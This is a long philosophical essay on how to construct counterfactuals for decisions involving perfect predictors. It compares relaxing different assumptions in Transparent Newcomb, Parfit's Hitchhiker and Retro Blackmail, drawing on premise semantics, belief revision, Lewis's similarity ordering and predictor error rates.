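Leong describes erasing the Observation as a slight change to the problem, but the result is very close to the opaque problem. Whether that change is slight depends on your decision theory. Followers of FDT and UDT one-box in both problems, so swapping one for the other makes little difference to them. A follower of EDT treats the two problems differently if the predictor can err, because in one of them they see the million. For them, an argument that begins by removing that observation is about a different problem.

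The commenter who objects that forgetting leaves too much open expects such disputes to mostly disappear once somebody specifies the problem formally. Either the formal description will require the forgetting, which the commenter finds odd, or it will require us to reason about impossible acts, which the commenter thinks more likely. Leong replies that a formal description already reflects a view about what the problem means, so he still has to justify the forgetting and the commenter still has to justify caring about the results of impossible acts.

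In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, from November 2019, Leong admitted that having to forget the full box had "always felt kind of shaky". He still mostly agreed that only one act fits the description and that we have to give something up to compare that act with another. But he now thought deleting the observation was harder to defend than weakening it to say that you either see a full box or are only simulated seeing one. He called talk of erasure "incredibly misleading" and wanted to ask which assumption to erase or relax. He added that what counts as the same problem is a matter of social convention.

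In February 2020, *Reference Post* still listed the erasure model beside CDT and FDT as a way to construct counterfactuals, though Leong now described it as removing "an assumption", without specifying an observation. In *Why 1-boxing doesn’t imply backwards causation*, he says he no longer endorses the model. He still holds that a counterfactual should be consistent and can have a different past, which was the part of the model that made one-boxing the better choice.

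In Retro Blackmail, the approach erases the arrival of the demand and then compares systems that would pay, which lose $100 million, with systems that would refuse, which lose nothing. It therefore recommends refusing.

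## Relaxing an assumption, and choosing which one

Erasing an observation is one case of the general method of relaxing an assumption. Giving up Observation, the Rule or Accuracy would each make two-boxing possible, but a two-boxer would get $1,000 without Observation and $1,001,000 without the Rule or Accuracy. Since one-boxing gets $1,000,000, two-boxing is $999,000 worse if we give up Observation and $1,000 better if we give up either of the others.

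The hitchhiker's choice also depends on which assumption you drop. If you drop Observation, a hitchhiker who would keep his money is still in the desert and gets −1,000,000. If you drop the Rule or Accuracy, he is in town and gets 0, which is better than the −50 he would get by paying.

Giving up two statements might leave you with too little to work out a payoff. If you give up both Observation and the Rule, for example, Box B could be full or empty. It makes sense to give up only one, which still leaves three ways to proceed.

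### The same choice in ordinary counterfactuals

Counterfactuals that don't involve predictors require the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces the problem to Nelson Goodman, who in 1947 considered a match that nobody strikes. When we say that the match would have lit if you had struck it, we assume that it is dry and that the room contains oxygen. We can't keep every actual fact, because one of them is that the match didn't light. Goodman suggested keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match. But a cotenable fact seems to be one that would still hold if you struck the match, so the definition explains one counterfactual using another.

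In the boxes case, asking whether Observation is cotenable with Choice means asking whether Box B would still be full if you took both boxes, which is the question we started with.

The original edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds a case similar to the predictor's. Someone wants to prevent a fire and will strike a match only if it is wet. The match is in fact dry. It now seems false that the match would have lit if that person had struck it, because it would have been wet. We give up the fact that the match is dry and keep the fact that the person would strike it only if it were wet. One-boxers reason the same way about the full box. When they consider taking both boxes, they give up the fact that it contains the million and keep the facts about the predictor.

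Premise semantics is a family of theories that turn this into a procedure. A counterfactual is true if its "if" part, together with suitable further premises, implies its "then" part. Nicholas Rescher defended an early version in the 1960s, and the linguist Angelika Kratzer later developed an influential one. In Kratzer's version, a conversation's context supplies some background facts that we must keep and others that we try to keep. A premise set contains the supposition, all the facts we must keep, and as many of the others as can be added without contradiction. There can be several premise sets, and the counterfactual is true only if every one implies the "then" part.

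W. V. Quine's example of the composers Bizet and Verdi shows what happens when there is more than one premise set. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. One premise set keeps Verdi's nationality, which implies that Bizet would have been Italian if the two had been compatriots. Another keeps Bizet's, which implies that Verdi would have been French. Neither conclusion follows from both sets, so neither counterfactual is true.

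If Observation, the Rule and Accuracy are all negotiable, the boxes give three premise sets. Every set implies that a two-boxer would get either $1,000 or $1,001,000, but no single payoff follows from all three, so they don't settle whether two-boxing pays more than $1,000,000. Rescher resolved such ties by ranking the premises and giving up the lowest-ranked first. One-boxing is better if the Rule and Accuracy rank above Observation, and two-boxing is better if Observation and the Rule rank above Accuracy.

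### Laws, facts and what depends on what

One natural ranking puts laws and generalisations above particular facts. Frank Veltman's version of premise semantics does this by holding laws fixed and making the smallest change to the facts. If we treat the Rule and Accuracy together as a law, so that nobody ever takes both boxes while Box B is full, the procedure runs as follows.

1. List the actual facts: Box B is full, and you take it alone.
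2. Find the smallest group of facts that implies the rest, given the law. Here that is just "Box B is full", because the law then implies that you take it alone. The reverse doesn't hold, since a person can take Box B alone when it is empty.
3. Remove as little as possible from this group, so that it no longer implies that you take one box. The only thing to remove is "Box B is full".
4. Add the supposition that you take both boxes, and consider every case the law allows. Box B is empty in all of them, so you get $1,000.

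This is a good result for one-boxers, but it depends on treating Accuracy as a law. If Accuracy is only a fact about today's prediction, there are two smallest groups of facts. The first is that Box B is full and you take it alone, and the second is that Box B is full and the prediction is right. You could give up either fact in the second group to allow two-boxing. Box B may then be full or empty, so two-boxing again has no definite payoff.

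Katrin Schulz found the same fault in a simpler case, where the right answer is obvious. A light is on exactly when switches A and B are both up. Switch A is up, switch B is down, and the light is off. If switch B had been up, the light would have been on. Veltman's procedure doesn't give this answer, because "switch A is up" and "the light is off" together imply that switch B is down. The procedure therefore allows you to suppose that switch B is up by keeping the light off and putting switch A down instead.

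Schulz argues that we should give up only what depends on the fact we are changing. If we change the position of switch B, we give up the state of the light, which depends on it, but keep the position of switch A, which doesn't. The same rule helps the two-boxer. Whether today's prediction is right depends partly on what you do, but the contents of Box B do not causally depend on it. So we keep the assumption that the box is full and give up Accuracy.

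Schulz implements the idea with causal models, in which you change a variable directly, cut its links to its usual causes, and then update whatever it affects. The result depends on which variable you change. Box B stays full if you change your act, but it is empty if you change the disposition that the predictor examined, because that also changes the prediction.

### Giving up a belief

Philosophers of belief have a similar theory about what to give up when you stop believing something. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard version in 1985. Contracting your beliefs by a statement means removing enough of them that the rest no longer imply it. To suppose that you take both boxes, you first contract your beliefs by "I won't take both boxes", and then add that you will. This method is called the Levi identity, after Isaac Levi, who also argued that deliberation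 crowds out prediction.

If the list contains only Observation, the Rule and Accuracy, contraction starts from the largest parts of the list that don't imply that you take one box. There are three, each with two statements. A selection function then chooses the best part or parts, and you keep only the statements that all the chosen parts share. If it chooses all three, you keep nothing from the list, because no statement appears in every part. If it chooses one, you get one of the payoffs already described.

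The theory constrains how such a function may behave but doesn't determine which part is best. Gärdenfors and Makinson later added an order of "entrenchment", in which you give up the less entrenched beliefs first, but logic alone doesn't determine that order.

The order may also differ between learning something and supposing it. If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but it doesn't follow that someone else would have if Oswald hadn't. We hold fixed that somebody killed Kennedy when we judge the first claim, but not when we judge the second. Similarly, if you watched a person take both boxes with the million in plain view, you would believe what you saw and conclude that the predictor had made a mistake or broken its rule. That would be a sensible conclusion, but it doesn't settle what would have happened if you had taken both.

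### From deleting to weakening

Leong's later proposal keeps the Rule and Accuracy but replaces "you see a full box" with "you see a full box, or the predictor simulates you seeing one". The new assumption is weaker because an either-or statement rules out fewer cases than either of its parts. It is true of one-boxers because they actually see a full box, and of two-boxers because the predictor simulates them seeing one. The two-boxers then find the real box empty.

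Leong grants that this is nearly the same as deletion. If the predictor simulates everyone in front of a full box, the new statement excludes nobody. He prefers the "or" because it makes it easier to argue that the problem is still the same.

This has some merit, since the two-boxer still responds to a full box, though only in the simulation. It could help with the defiant person, who takes only Box B when it is empty but takes both boxes in the simulation, so we could count them as a two-boxer. But we would also have to weaken Choice to "you take both boxes, or the predictor simulates you taking both". Leong doesn't do this, and simply calls it trivial to pick the best of the consistent cases.

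The "or" also gives no reason to weaken Observation rather than another assumption. We could change Accuracy to "the prediction is right, or you take both boxes from a full Box B". This is also weaker than the original and makes no difference to one-boxers, but it allows a two-boxer to leave with $1,001,000. We could also weaken Accuracy by allowing the predictor a small chance of error.

Leong's addition looks less contrived than mine because simulating people is a plausible way to predict them. But the usual statement of the problem doesn't mention simulation, and a predictor might instead prove a theorem about an agent's source code. Then there would be no simulated full box, and a two-boxer would satisfy neither half of the weakened statement.

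One commenter thought no such argument was needed, and wrote a small computer program to show that two-boxing in the transparent problem was a consistent outcome. Leong replied that a proof can be valid while its premises misdescribe the problem. In the usual version of the problem, you see a full box. He agreed with reinterpreting this to mean that you or a simulation of you sees one, but objected to making that change without stating it.

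### Reading the wording

If logic doesn't determine which assumption to relax, the wording of the problem might. Leong observes that some statements in a decision problem seem to hold whatever you do, while others may describe only what actually happens. His examples include these contrasts.

| Seems to hold whatever you do | May hold only in the actual case |
|---|---|
| Omega is a perfect predictor. | An infallible source tells you that Omega will predict your choice correctly. |
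| The first box always contains $1,000. | The first box contains $1,000. |
| The box contains either nothing or $1 million. | In this case, it contains $1 million. |

He adds that a phrase like "the game works as follows" suggests that what comes next holds in every counterfactual, since decision problems are normally about winning within the rules. Likewise, saying that a box contains either nothing or $1 million would have little point if the sentence concerned only the actual box.

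By this test, the usual wording of the transparent problem favours one-boxing. It introduces a perfect predictor and a general rule for filling Box B, and only then describes what you see. Observation looks like the local statement, so it is the one to relax.

Leong notes that this could count against his erasure approach. The text may already imply which statements are general, in which case nothing needs erasing, or it may be ambiguous, in which case the real task is to work out what it means. He concludes that social convention decides what an ambiguous problem means, because a problem whose meaning could be proved mathematically wouldn't be ambiguous.

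He admits that this is puzzling, since a good decision surely isn't just a matter of convention. Part of the puzzle disappears if we separate the meaning of a problem from its solution. Convention can determine which problem a text describes, just as it determines what "bank" means, but it doesn't follow that convention determines which act is best in that problem.

But somebody standing in front of the boxes has no text to interpret. Suppose two writers describe the same event. One calls Omega a perfect predictor, and the other says that an infallible source has vouched for today's prediction. It would be strange if the number of boxes the person ought to take depended on the writer's wording.

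The wording should matter only if it reflects a real difference, such as whether Omega examined her character or made a lucky guess. If you guess heads and a coin lands tails, you would have been right had you guessed tails. You could instead hold fixed that your guess was wrong, and conclude that the coin would have landed heads had you guessed tails. That is consistent but silly, because the mismatch between guess and coin was a coincidence.

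The match between a perfect predictor's forecast and your choice isn't a coincidence. This seems to me the best reason to keep Accuracy, and it depends on how the predictor works, not on how anyone describes it. It won't persuade a follower of CDT, who accepts the reliable link but denies that your present act affects the forecast.

### Staying close to the actual world

David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals offers a more principled ranking. On his theory, a counterfactual is true if, among the possible worlds where the "if" part is true, the "then" part holds in those closest to the actual world.

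Lewis at first measured closeness by overall similarity, and Kit Fine showed that this doesn't work. If President Nixon had pressed a button to launch nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses the button and a short circuit stops the launch is much more like ours than one devastated by war. Lewis responded in 1979 with a ranked list of priorities.

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
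2. Make the region of space and time in which the two worlds match exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

Suppose you see the million and are about to take Box B alone. In one possible world, everything is the same until the moment of choice, when a few neurons misfire and you take both boxes. In another, you have been a two-boxer for years, and the predictor left Box B empty. By Lewis's priorities, the first world is closer because it matches ours for longer, even though it contains one small violation of the laws of nature. Box B is still full in that world, and the predictor is wrong. We therefore give up Accuracy, and two-boxing gets you $1,000 more than one-boxing.

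This would hold even if the predictor's accuracy were a law of nature, because one wrong prediction would be only a small, local violation of that law. The result changes only if a wrong prediction is impossible in the strictest sense. Then there would be no possible world in which you take both boxes when Box B is full, so Box B would be empty in the closest worlds where you take both.

Lewis's priorities don't fit every ordinary judgment. If you decline to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, it seems true that you would have won if you had bet. In judging this, we hold fixed the result of a toss that came after your decision. Lewis gave little or no weight to facts of that kind, and he admitted that he didn't know why such cases came out differently. The natural explanation is that your bet wouldn't have affected the coin. By that standard too, Box B stays full, because your choice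 doesn't affect what's in it.

#### Gallow's puzzle

Lewis's approach also has a drawback in a deterministic world. Gallow shows this by adding two claims to the pair already described. Each of the four is plausible, but they can't all be true.

1. If you had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle, meaning no violation of a law of nature.
2. If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
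3. If you had chosen differently, at least one thing that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would have been true, then anything they jointly imply would have been true as well.

In a deterministic world, the initial conditions and the absence of miracles together imply every actual truth. If both would have been the same, then by the fourth claim every actual truth would have remained true. This contradicts the third claim, which is hard to give up because comparing options is pointless if nothing would have been different.

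Lewis accepts a small miracle, whereas Cian Dorr accepts different initial conditions. This difference could determine which assumption we relax in the case of the boxes. Suppose the predictor is accurate because it calculates your choice from the laws and the state of your brain. If we follow Dorr and keep the laws but change the past, the predictor would have foreseen two-boxing and left Box B empty, so we would relax Observation. If we follow Lewis and keep the past but allow a miracle, Box B would still be full, so we would relax Accuracy.

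Gallow adapts a pair of bets from Arif Ahmed to show the problem with each answer. In both, you are certain that the world is deterministic and that no miracle ever happens.

| | No miracle ever happens | A miracle happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A pays | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B pays | $1 | $11 |

Bet A is plainly better, but a follower of CDT who accepts Lewis's view will prefer bet B. If she is going to take bet A, she will win $10, but choosing bet B would have taken a miracle and so would have paid $11. If she is going to take bet B, she will win $1, but choosing bet A would have taken a miracle and so would have paid nothing. Bet B looks better in both cases. A similar bet on the initial conditions raises the same problem for Dorr's view.

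A forum commenter makes a related point about a demon that searches for violations of physics and destroys the universe if it finds one. It never finds any, so it shouldn't affect anyone's decisions. But if acting differently would have required a miracle, then the demon would have destroyed the universe had you done anything else.

Taking both boxes when Box B is full is a little like taking bet B. Its advantage comes from a world where the predictor is wrong, and you are certain that it isn't. A two-boxer can answer that the money doesn't depend on the error, since the $1,000 is already in Box A and the million in Box B, whereas bet B pays $11 only because a miracle happens.

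Gallow himself rejects the fourth claim. He accepts that if you had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle. He also accepts that if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been the same. But he denies that we may draw conclusions from the two combined. His account holds fixed whatever your act doesn't cause. That includes the contents of Box B, but apparently not the success of the prediction, which depends partly on your act. So a follower of CDT might avoid the bad bets and still take both boxes.

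#### Acting out of character

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Why would you do that?*, finds the same kind of difficulty in motives. You are afraid of heights, so you stay away from the edge of a cliff. If you had gone to the edge, either you would have been unafraid or you would have gone because of a glitch in your brain. If you would have been unafraid, going might look better than staying, only because life without the fear is better. If it was a glitch, you would have turned round at once, puzzled and disturbed, and looked for a doctor. Neither situation is the one you want to consider when deciding whether to go.

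Both possibilities have counterparts when you are in front of the full box. Relaxing Accuracy treats your two-boxing as a glitch that the predictor missed. Relaxing Observation, at least as Leong does it, makes you a two-boxer by nature. The cliff example shows why this is risky: being a different sort of person might bring benefits or harms unrelated to the act you are considering. We would have to let your character affect the prediction but not the other things you care about.

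In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow gives the example that if he had worn a pink shirt today, Bob wouldn't have noticed. Bob would have noticed a shirt of another colour suddenly turning pink in front of him, so we imagine that the shirt was pink all day. Gallow suggests that we hold certain presuppositions fixed, such as that shirts don't change colour, and consider only the closest worlds in which they are true.

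The shirt example shows that an earlier difference can be more natural than a sudden one. If we presuppose that predictions are right, the closest world in which you take both boxes has an empty Box B. But we could equally presuppose that Box B is full. Gallow concedes that his account is only a framework until someone explains where the presuppositions come from. Schwarz adds that decision theory needs its own restrictions, because some readings that sound natural in conversation, including those on which the past would have been different, are wrong for making decisions.

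### Judging by results in advance

A more practical test is to ask which relaxation would serve you best if you had to adopt one before the predictor examined you. In every problem discussed so far, the best choice is to relax Observation.

| Problem | If you relax Observation | If you relax Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's Hitchhiker | You would pay, so you end with −50. | You would keep the money, so you end with −1,000,000. |
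| Transparent Newcomb | You would one-box, so you get $1,000,000. | You would two-box, so you get $1,000. |
| Retro Blackmail | You would refuse, so you lose nothing. | You would pay, so you lose $100 million. |

In Retro Blackmail, relaxing Accuracy means assuming that the demand has arrived even though you will refuse it. Refusing then costs $150 million and paying costs $100 million, so you pay. The researcher foresees this and makes the demand. Relaxing the Rule would lead to the same result.

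Two-boxers can object that the test assumes its conclusion. It evaluates your choice from a time when Box B is still empty and the predictor may or may not fill it, which already sets aside what you saw. If you judged from the moment you see the million, you would compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and relaxing Accuracy would look better. So the test can't give an independent reason to relax Observation.

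I think the objection shows that the test doesn't work as a proof. The test is still useful to people who really do choose in advance. Someone writing a program that will later face the predictor can consistently write either a one-boxer or a two-boxer, and can compare the two without relaxing any assumption. Even a follower of CDT would write the one-boxer, because the program's design affects the prediction. This gives the programmer a good reason to build an agent that relaxes Observation, but it doesn't show that taking both boxes would be a mistake for an agent who already sees the million.

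### Leaving the ranking to the agent

Perhaps no ranking is correct for everyone. Abram Demski, who works on theories of rational agency, draws an analogy with probability. The people who worked out the axioms of probability asked what makes a set of beliefs coherent. For example, your probabilities for rain and no rain should add up to 1. They could do this without first finding the correct degree of belief in every statement. Demski suggests allowing agents a wide range of counterfactuals and looking for similar constraints on those counterfactuals.

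The most permissive version needs only one constraint. If you accept that a result would follow from an act, and you then perform the act, the result must occur. You can therefore test a counterfactual by performing the act it supposes. Under this constraint, a rational agent in Newcomb's problem can still accept counterfactuals that favour two-boxing.

Demski thinks this is too permissive. He argues that what you expect when you suppose an act should equal what you expect conditional on performing it. Otherwise, somebody could sell you a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose you money. In the opaque problem, this rules out the two-boxer's view that taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever one-boxing would have brought, because Box B is empty conditional on two-boxing.

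Neither constraint helps when you can see the million in Box B. Nobody can test the claim that two-boxing when Box B is full would pay $1,001,000, because nobody ever does it. Since the act has probability zero, the conditional expectation that your counterfactual is supposed to match is also undefined. You could expect $1,000, $1,001,000 or $5,000,000 without breaking either constraint. Demski doesn't claim to cover every such case, and says that his proposals don't deal with problems that call for an updateless approach.

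Demski does want some gap between what agents suppose and what they can prove about themselves. In a problem called Troll Bridge, a troll destroys a bridge if an agent crosses it because of faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and a collapse is worth −10. An agent that always equates its two kinds of expectation can prove that crossing would be disastrous and so never cross, although it could apparently have crossed safely. Demski would let the agent keep expecting 10 from crossing while it examines the supposed proof, which then fails.

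A two-boxer facing the million similarly needs to be free to consider an act that contradicts what they can work out about themselves. But being free to consider the act isn't enough to work out how much it would pay. Demski describes his proposal as a rough sketch and hasn't yet worked out the extra constraints in detail.

### Whether every account is circular

Leong later suspected that any account of counterfactuals has to rely on them. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, he argues that they are tools we construct, though evolution shaped us to construct them in ways that are grounded in reality. We make tools because they are useful, but judging a tool useful means comparing how we would manage with and without it, which is itself counterfactual reasoning.

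The worry applies to the test of judging in advance, because we can't say that you do better by relaxing Observation without saying how you would have done if you had relaxed something else. Leong doesn't think circularity makes counterfactuals useless. He believes that justification in general either goes in a circle or stops at something we can't justify, and he finds the circle more acceptable. He offered a $1,000 prize for the best post engaging with the idea.

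The winner, a forum user called tailcalled, replied in *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and causality determines how each fares. Evolution can therefore favour something resembling true counterfactual reasoning without any prior theory of it.

We could try the same with the boxes by sending a thousand people past the predictor who would take only Box B on seeing it full, and a thousand who would take both boxes whatever they saw. Each member of the first group leaves with $1,000,000, and each member of the second with $1,000. We can count this money without supposing that anyone acted differently. But to apply the result to yourself, you have to assume that you would have fared as the others did if you had been like them. Nobody in either group takes both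 boxes when Box B is full, so a two-boxer can't learn from the experiment what that would have paid.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that studying counterfactuals in general would help. On this view, decision theory should determine which counterfactuals to use in making decisions. A follower of CDT would then relax Accuracy because CDT holds the contents of the boxes fixed, and a follower of FDT would relax Observation because FDT lets the prediction vary. Neither could cite their choice of which assumption to relax as independent evidence for their theory.

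## Allowing the predictor a small chance of error

A common way to avoid the contradiction is to give the predictor an error rate *e* above zero. This goes further than dropping Accuracy for one imagined choice, because the predictor then makes actual mistakes, so some two-boxers find Box B full.

*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* describes a driver of this kind. Each hitchhiker she meets gets a random number from 1 to 10,000. If the number is 1, she takes him to town whether or not he would pay. Otherwise, she predicts his choice perfectly. A hitchhiker who never pays can now reach town. Even if his number is 120, we can easily imagine that it was 1 and ask what he would do in town.

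### Before and after you see the million

A hitchhiker who pays reaches town whatever the number is, and ends with −50. One who never pays ends with 0 if the number is 1 and with −1,000,000 otherwise. His average is

(1/10,000) × 0 + (9,999/10,000) × (−1,000,000) = −999,900.

In the desert, paying is clearly the better plan, but a hitchhiker in town would still save 50 by refusing.

Transparent Newcomb works the same way. Suppose that, with probability *e*, the predictor is wrong about what you would do on seeing a full Box B. One person takes only Box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. Another always takes both. Their average payoffs are:

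- One-boxing on a full box: (1 − *e*) × $1,000,000 + *e* × $1,000 = $1,000,000 − $999,000*e*
- Always two-boxing: *e* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *e*) × $1,000 = $1,000 + $1,000,000*e*

The one-boxer does better on average if *e* is below 999/1,999, or about 0.4998, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

| Error rate | Average for one-boxing on a full box | Average for always two-boxing | Gain from two-boxing once you see the million, under EDT |
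|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900,100 | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $990,010 | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.01% | $999,900 | $1,100 | $1,000 |
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Undefined |

The last column follows from the usual definition of conditional probability, in which the probability of X given Y is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of Y. EDT uses the expected payoff given that Box B is full and you take both boxes. If *e* is zero, that combination has probability zero, so the expected payoff is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero. At any error rate above zero, the expected payoff is $1,001,000.

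Suppose a thousand one-boxers and a thousand two-boxers face a predictor with an error rate of 1%. On average, 990 of the one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and ten leave with nothing. Ten of the two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and 990 leave with $1,000. With a perfect predictor, nobody takes both boxes when Box B is full. Here ten people do, and each leaves with $1,000 more than the one-boxers whose Box B was also full. As a group, though, the two-boxers leave with $979 million less than the one-boxers.

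With an error rate, every combination of observation and act has a definite payoff, but we still have to decide whether to compare the two groups or only the people who saw a full box.

This disagreement comes up in the comments on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he recommends paying the blackmailer $1. His blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT might receive the demand. One reader objects that the cases where FDT does worse are nearly all impossible if the predictor is perfect, and rare if it isn't. Schwarz agrees that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average. But he would rather ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and he admits he can't prove this is the right test.

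### Errors that don't help

An error rate above zero doesn't always make it possible for a non-payer to reach town. Suppose the driver sometimes leaves honest payers in the desert but never picks up anyone who would refuse to pay. A non-payer still can't reach town, because she would have to mistake him for someone who would pay.

We also need to know which predictions the error rate covers. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out a problem with transparent boxes when the predictor forecasts what you will actually do. If you would take one box on seeing the million and both boxes on seeing none, either forecast comes true. The predictor could leave Box B empty every time and never be wrong about you, so you couldn't infer your chance of finding the million from its error rate. The calculations above avoid this problem because their error rate applies to predictions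 of what you would do on seeing a full box.

EDT also requires the agent to be uncertain about her own choice. If she is certain that she will take one box, she gives two-boxing probability zero, and its value is again undefined, even if the predictor can err. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume that she isn't certain. One could justify this by saying that a stray cosmic ray might always hit her brain and change what she does.

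Their Cosmic Ray Problem shows that this kind of uncertainty can make things worse. An agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had hit her, and after the check-up she would be $900 worse off. So she takes the $1, and her belief turns out to be true.

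The same thing could happen in front of the full box. Suppose two-boxers find the million only when a cosmic ray has changed their choice after the prediction, and the check-up costs $2,000. A follower of EDT would expect $999,000 from two-boxing and $1,000,000 from one-boxing, so she would take one box. Her choice depends on what causes the errors, however rare they are.

Chance can also enter through the agent's own choice. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learning programs on the opaque problem with a predictor whose accuracy α ranges from 0.5 to 1. If a program takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The forecast is therefore a coin toss at α = 0.5, and at α = 1 the predictor forecasts one-boxing as often as the program one-boxes. With the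 experiment's payoffs, one-boxing is the best policy when α is above 0.55.

A predictor with α = 1 matches how often the program one-boxes, but it needn't be right about each choice. If the program tosses a coin to decide, the forecast is right only half the time. With transparent boxes, a predictor that worked this way would fill Box B half the time, and the program would then take both boxes in half of those cases. The program would therefore leave with $1,001,000 a quarter of the time, even though the predictor is perfect by the paper's standard.

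### Perfection as a limit

Treating a perfect predictor as the limit of imperfect ones supports one-boxing if you judge in advance and two-boxing if you judge after seeing the million. Once you have seen the million, EDT favours two-boxing by $1,000 at every error rate above zero, so taking the limit gives the same $1,000 advantage at zero. The averages calculated in advance approach $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing as *e* shrinks, which are exactly the payoffs with a perfect predictor.

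Leong objects to using the limit for a different reason. He thinks agents may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from one that almost never errs. In a later post, he explains that you lose nothing by committing to an inferior act in response to something you could never see. Once the driver can make a mistake, the commitment can leave you worse off, because some people who pay would have reached town anyway.

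A policy of paying costs little if you judge it in advance. Suppose a fraction *e* of hitchhikers get a lift whatever they would do. The policy costs each of them 50, which averages to 50*e* over all hitchhikers. With Leong's first driver the average is 0.005, and it falls steadily to zero as the driver becomes more accurate. For a person judging from town, the change is more abrupt, because refusing saves 50 at every error rate above zero, but at zero nobody who would refuse reaches town.

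An agent that took this as a reason to one-box only for perfect predictors would take both boxes against a predictor that errs once in a trillion times, and would average almost exactly $1,000. Even with a perfect predictor, it would collect the million only if it was certain the predictor was perfect. Neal leaves perfect predictors out of his analysis partly because he can't see how anyone could have that certainty.

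The opaque problem does not change in this way when the chance of error falls to zero. If the predictor is right with probability *R*, EDT gives one-boxing an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × *R*, and two-boxing $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *R*). Both formulas still work when *R* is 1, and they favour one-boxing whenever *R* is above 0.5005. Robert Nozick expected people to disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if it was right 60% of the time. Neal thinks many people would take only one box even then.

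Neal does believe that the right answer can change as accuracy improves, because a more accurate predictor may have to work differently. A predictor could reach moderate accuracy by using data on how often different groups, such as philosophy students, take one box. Neal would take both boxes from such a predictor. He argues that an accuracy of 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of each person's thoughts, and that this gives even a follower of CDT a reason to take one box.

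### Whose payoffs to average

Leong uses a problem he calls Imperfect Parfit's Hitchhiker to examine whether to judge before or after the observation. The driver always recognises people who will pay, but 1% of the time she picks up a hitchhiker regardless. A week after deciding whether to pay, each person who reached town learns whether they were in that 1%.

You reach town every time if you would pay, but only 1% of the time if you would refuse. Averaged over everyone in the desert, paying gives −50 and refusing gives −990,000. Averaged over only the people who reach town under each policy, paying gives −50 and refusing gives 0.

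Leong doubts that the problem has a real answer. He notes that both those who paid and those who refused will be content with their choice in the week before they learn the truth. A person who refused knows they were in the lucky 1%, and so would have reached town whatever they did. A person who paid thinks there is only a 1% chance they would have been picked up without paying.

He suspects that our sense of fairness makes paying look better than it is. To remove that influence, he imagines that the driver rescues your whole family and then demands that you let her execute a random half of you. You would surely look harder for a reason to refuse. But the problem has the same structure, so anyone who recommends paying $50 because people who pay do better on average should also recommend accepting the executions, provided that a one-in-a-hundred chance of rescue is worse than losing half the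 family.

Leong tries three rules for deciding whose payoffs count.

| People included in the average | Answer in the Imperfect Hitchhiker | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| For each option, those who would be in town if you chose it | Refuse | With a perfect driver, no refuser is in town, so there is nobody to average over. |
| For each pair of options, those who would be in town under either one | Pay | The rule can rank B above A, C above B, and A above C. |
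| Those who would be in town under at least one available option | Pay | An option that nobody would choose can change which of the others is best. |

He illustrates the difficulty with the third rule by adding a button that causes a catastrophe. Without the button, option A averages 3 and option B averages 4. If somebody pressed the button, a third person would wake up in town, so the rule now includes that person under every option. The average falls to 2 for A and −333 for B. Nobody would ever press the button, but adding it reverses the ranking of A and B.

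In reply, one commenter advises choosing the group to average over before anyone observes anything. That group would include all hitchhikers, and those who pay would do better on average. The commenter reasons that an agent that expected to meet the driver, and could rewrite its own decision procedure, would make itself pay. Leong accepts the calculation but says he is asking whether we should average over all hitchhikers. The commenter's argument, like the test of judging in advance, is convincing only for an agent still in the desert.

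### Trembling hands

Game theorists had a similar problem with plans for situations that never arise. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Such a strategy may still include a foolish response to a move the other player never makes, because that response never affects the outcome. In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, in which each player's hand sometimes trembles, so that every available move has at least a small probability. An equilibrium passes only if it is the limit of equilibria in games with smaller and smaller trembles.

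We can apply the test to a version of Retro Blackmail without a predictor, in which the researcher decides whether to make the demand and the AI system then decides whether to pay. It is a Nash equilibrium for the researcher to make no demand and for the system to plan to refuse, because the system never has to carry out its refusal. With trembles, the researcher sometimes makes the demand by mistake. Paying is then cheaper than refusing, so this equilibrium fails the test.

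A fallible predictor leads to a different result if the system judges in advance. Suppose the researcher misjudges the system with probability *e*. On average, a system that would refuse loses $150 million × *e*, and one that would pay loses $100 million × (1 − *e*), so refusing is better if *e* is below 0.4.

Both versions allow mistakes, but only the version with a predictor makes the chance of a demand depend on how the system would respond. In Selten's test, the system takes the researcher's strategy as given and looks for its own best reply. The trembling hand is therefore a good precedent for studying a perfect case through imperfect ones, but it doesn't justify ignoring the link between a policy and the prediction of it.

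### Conditional probability without division

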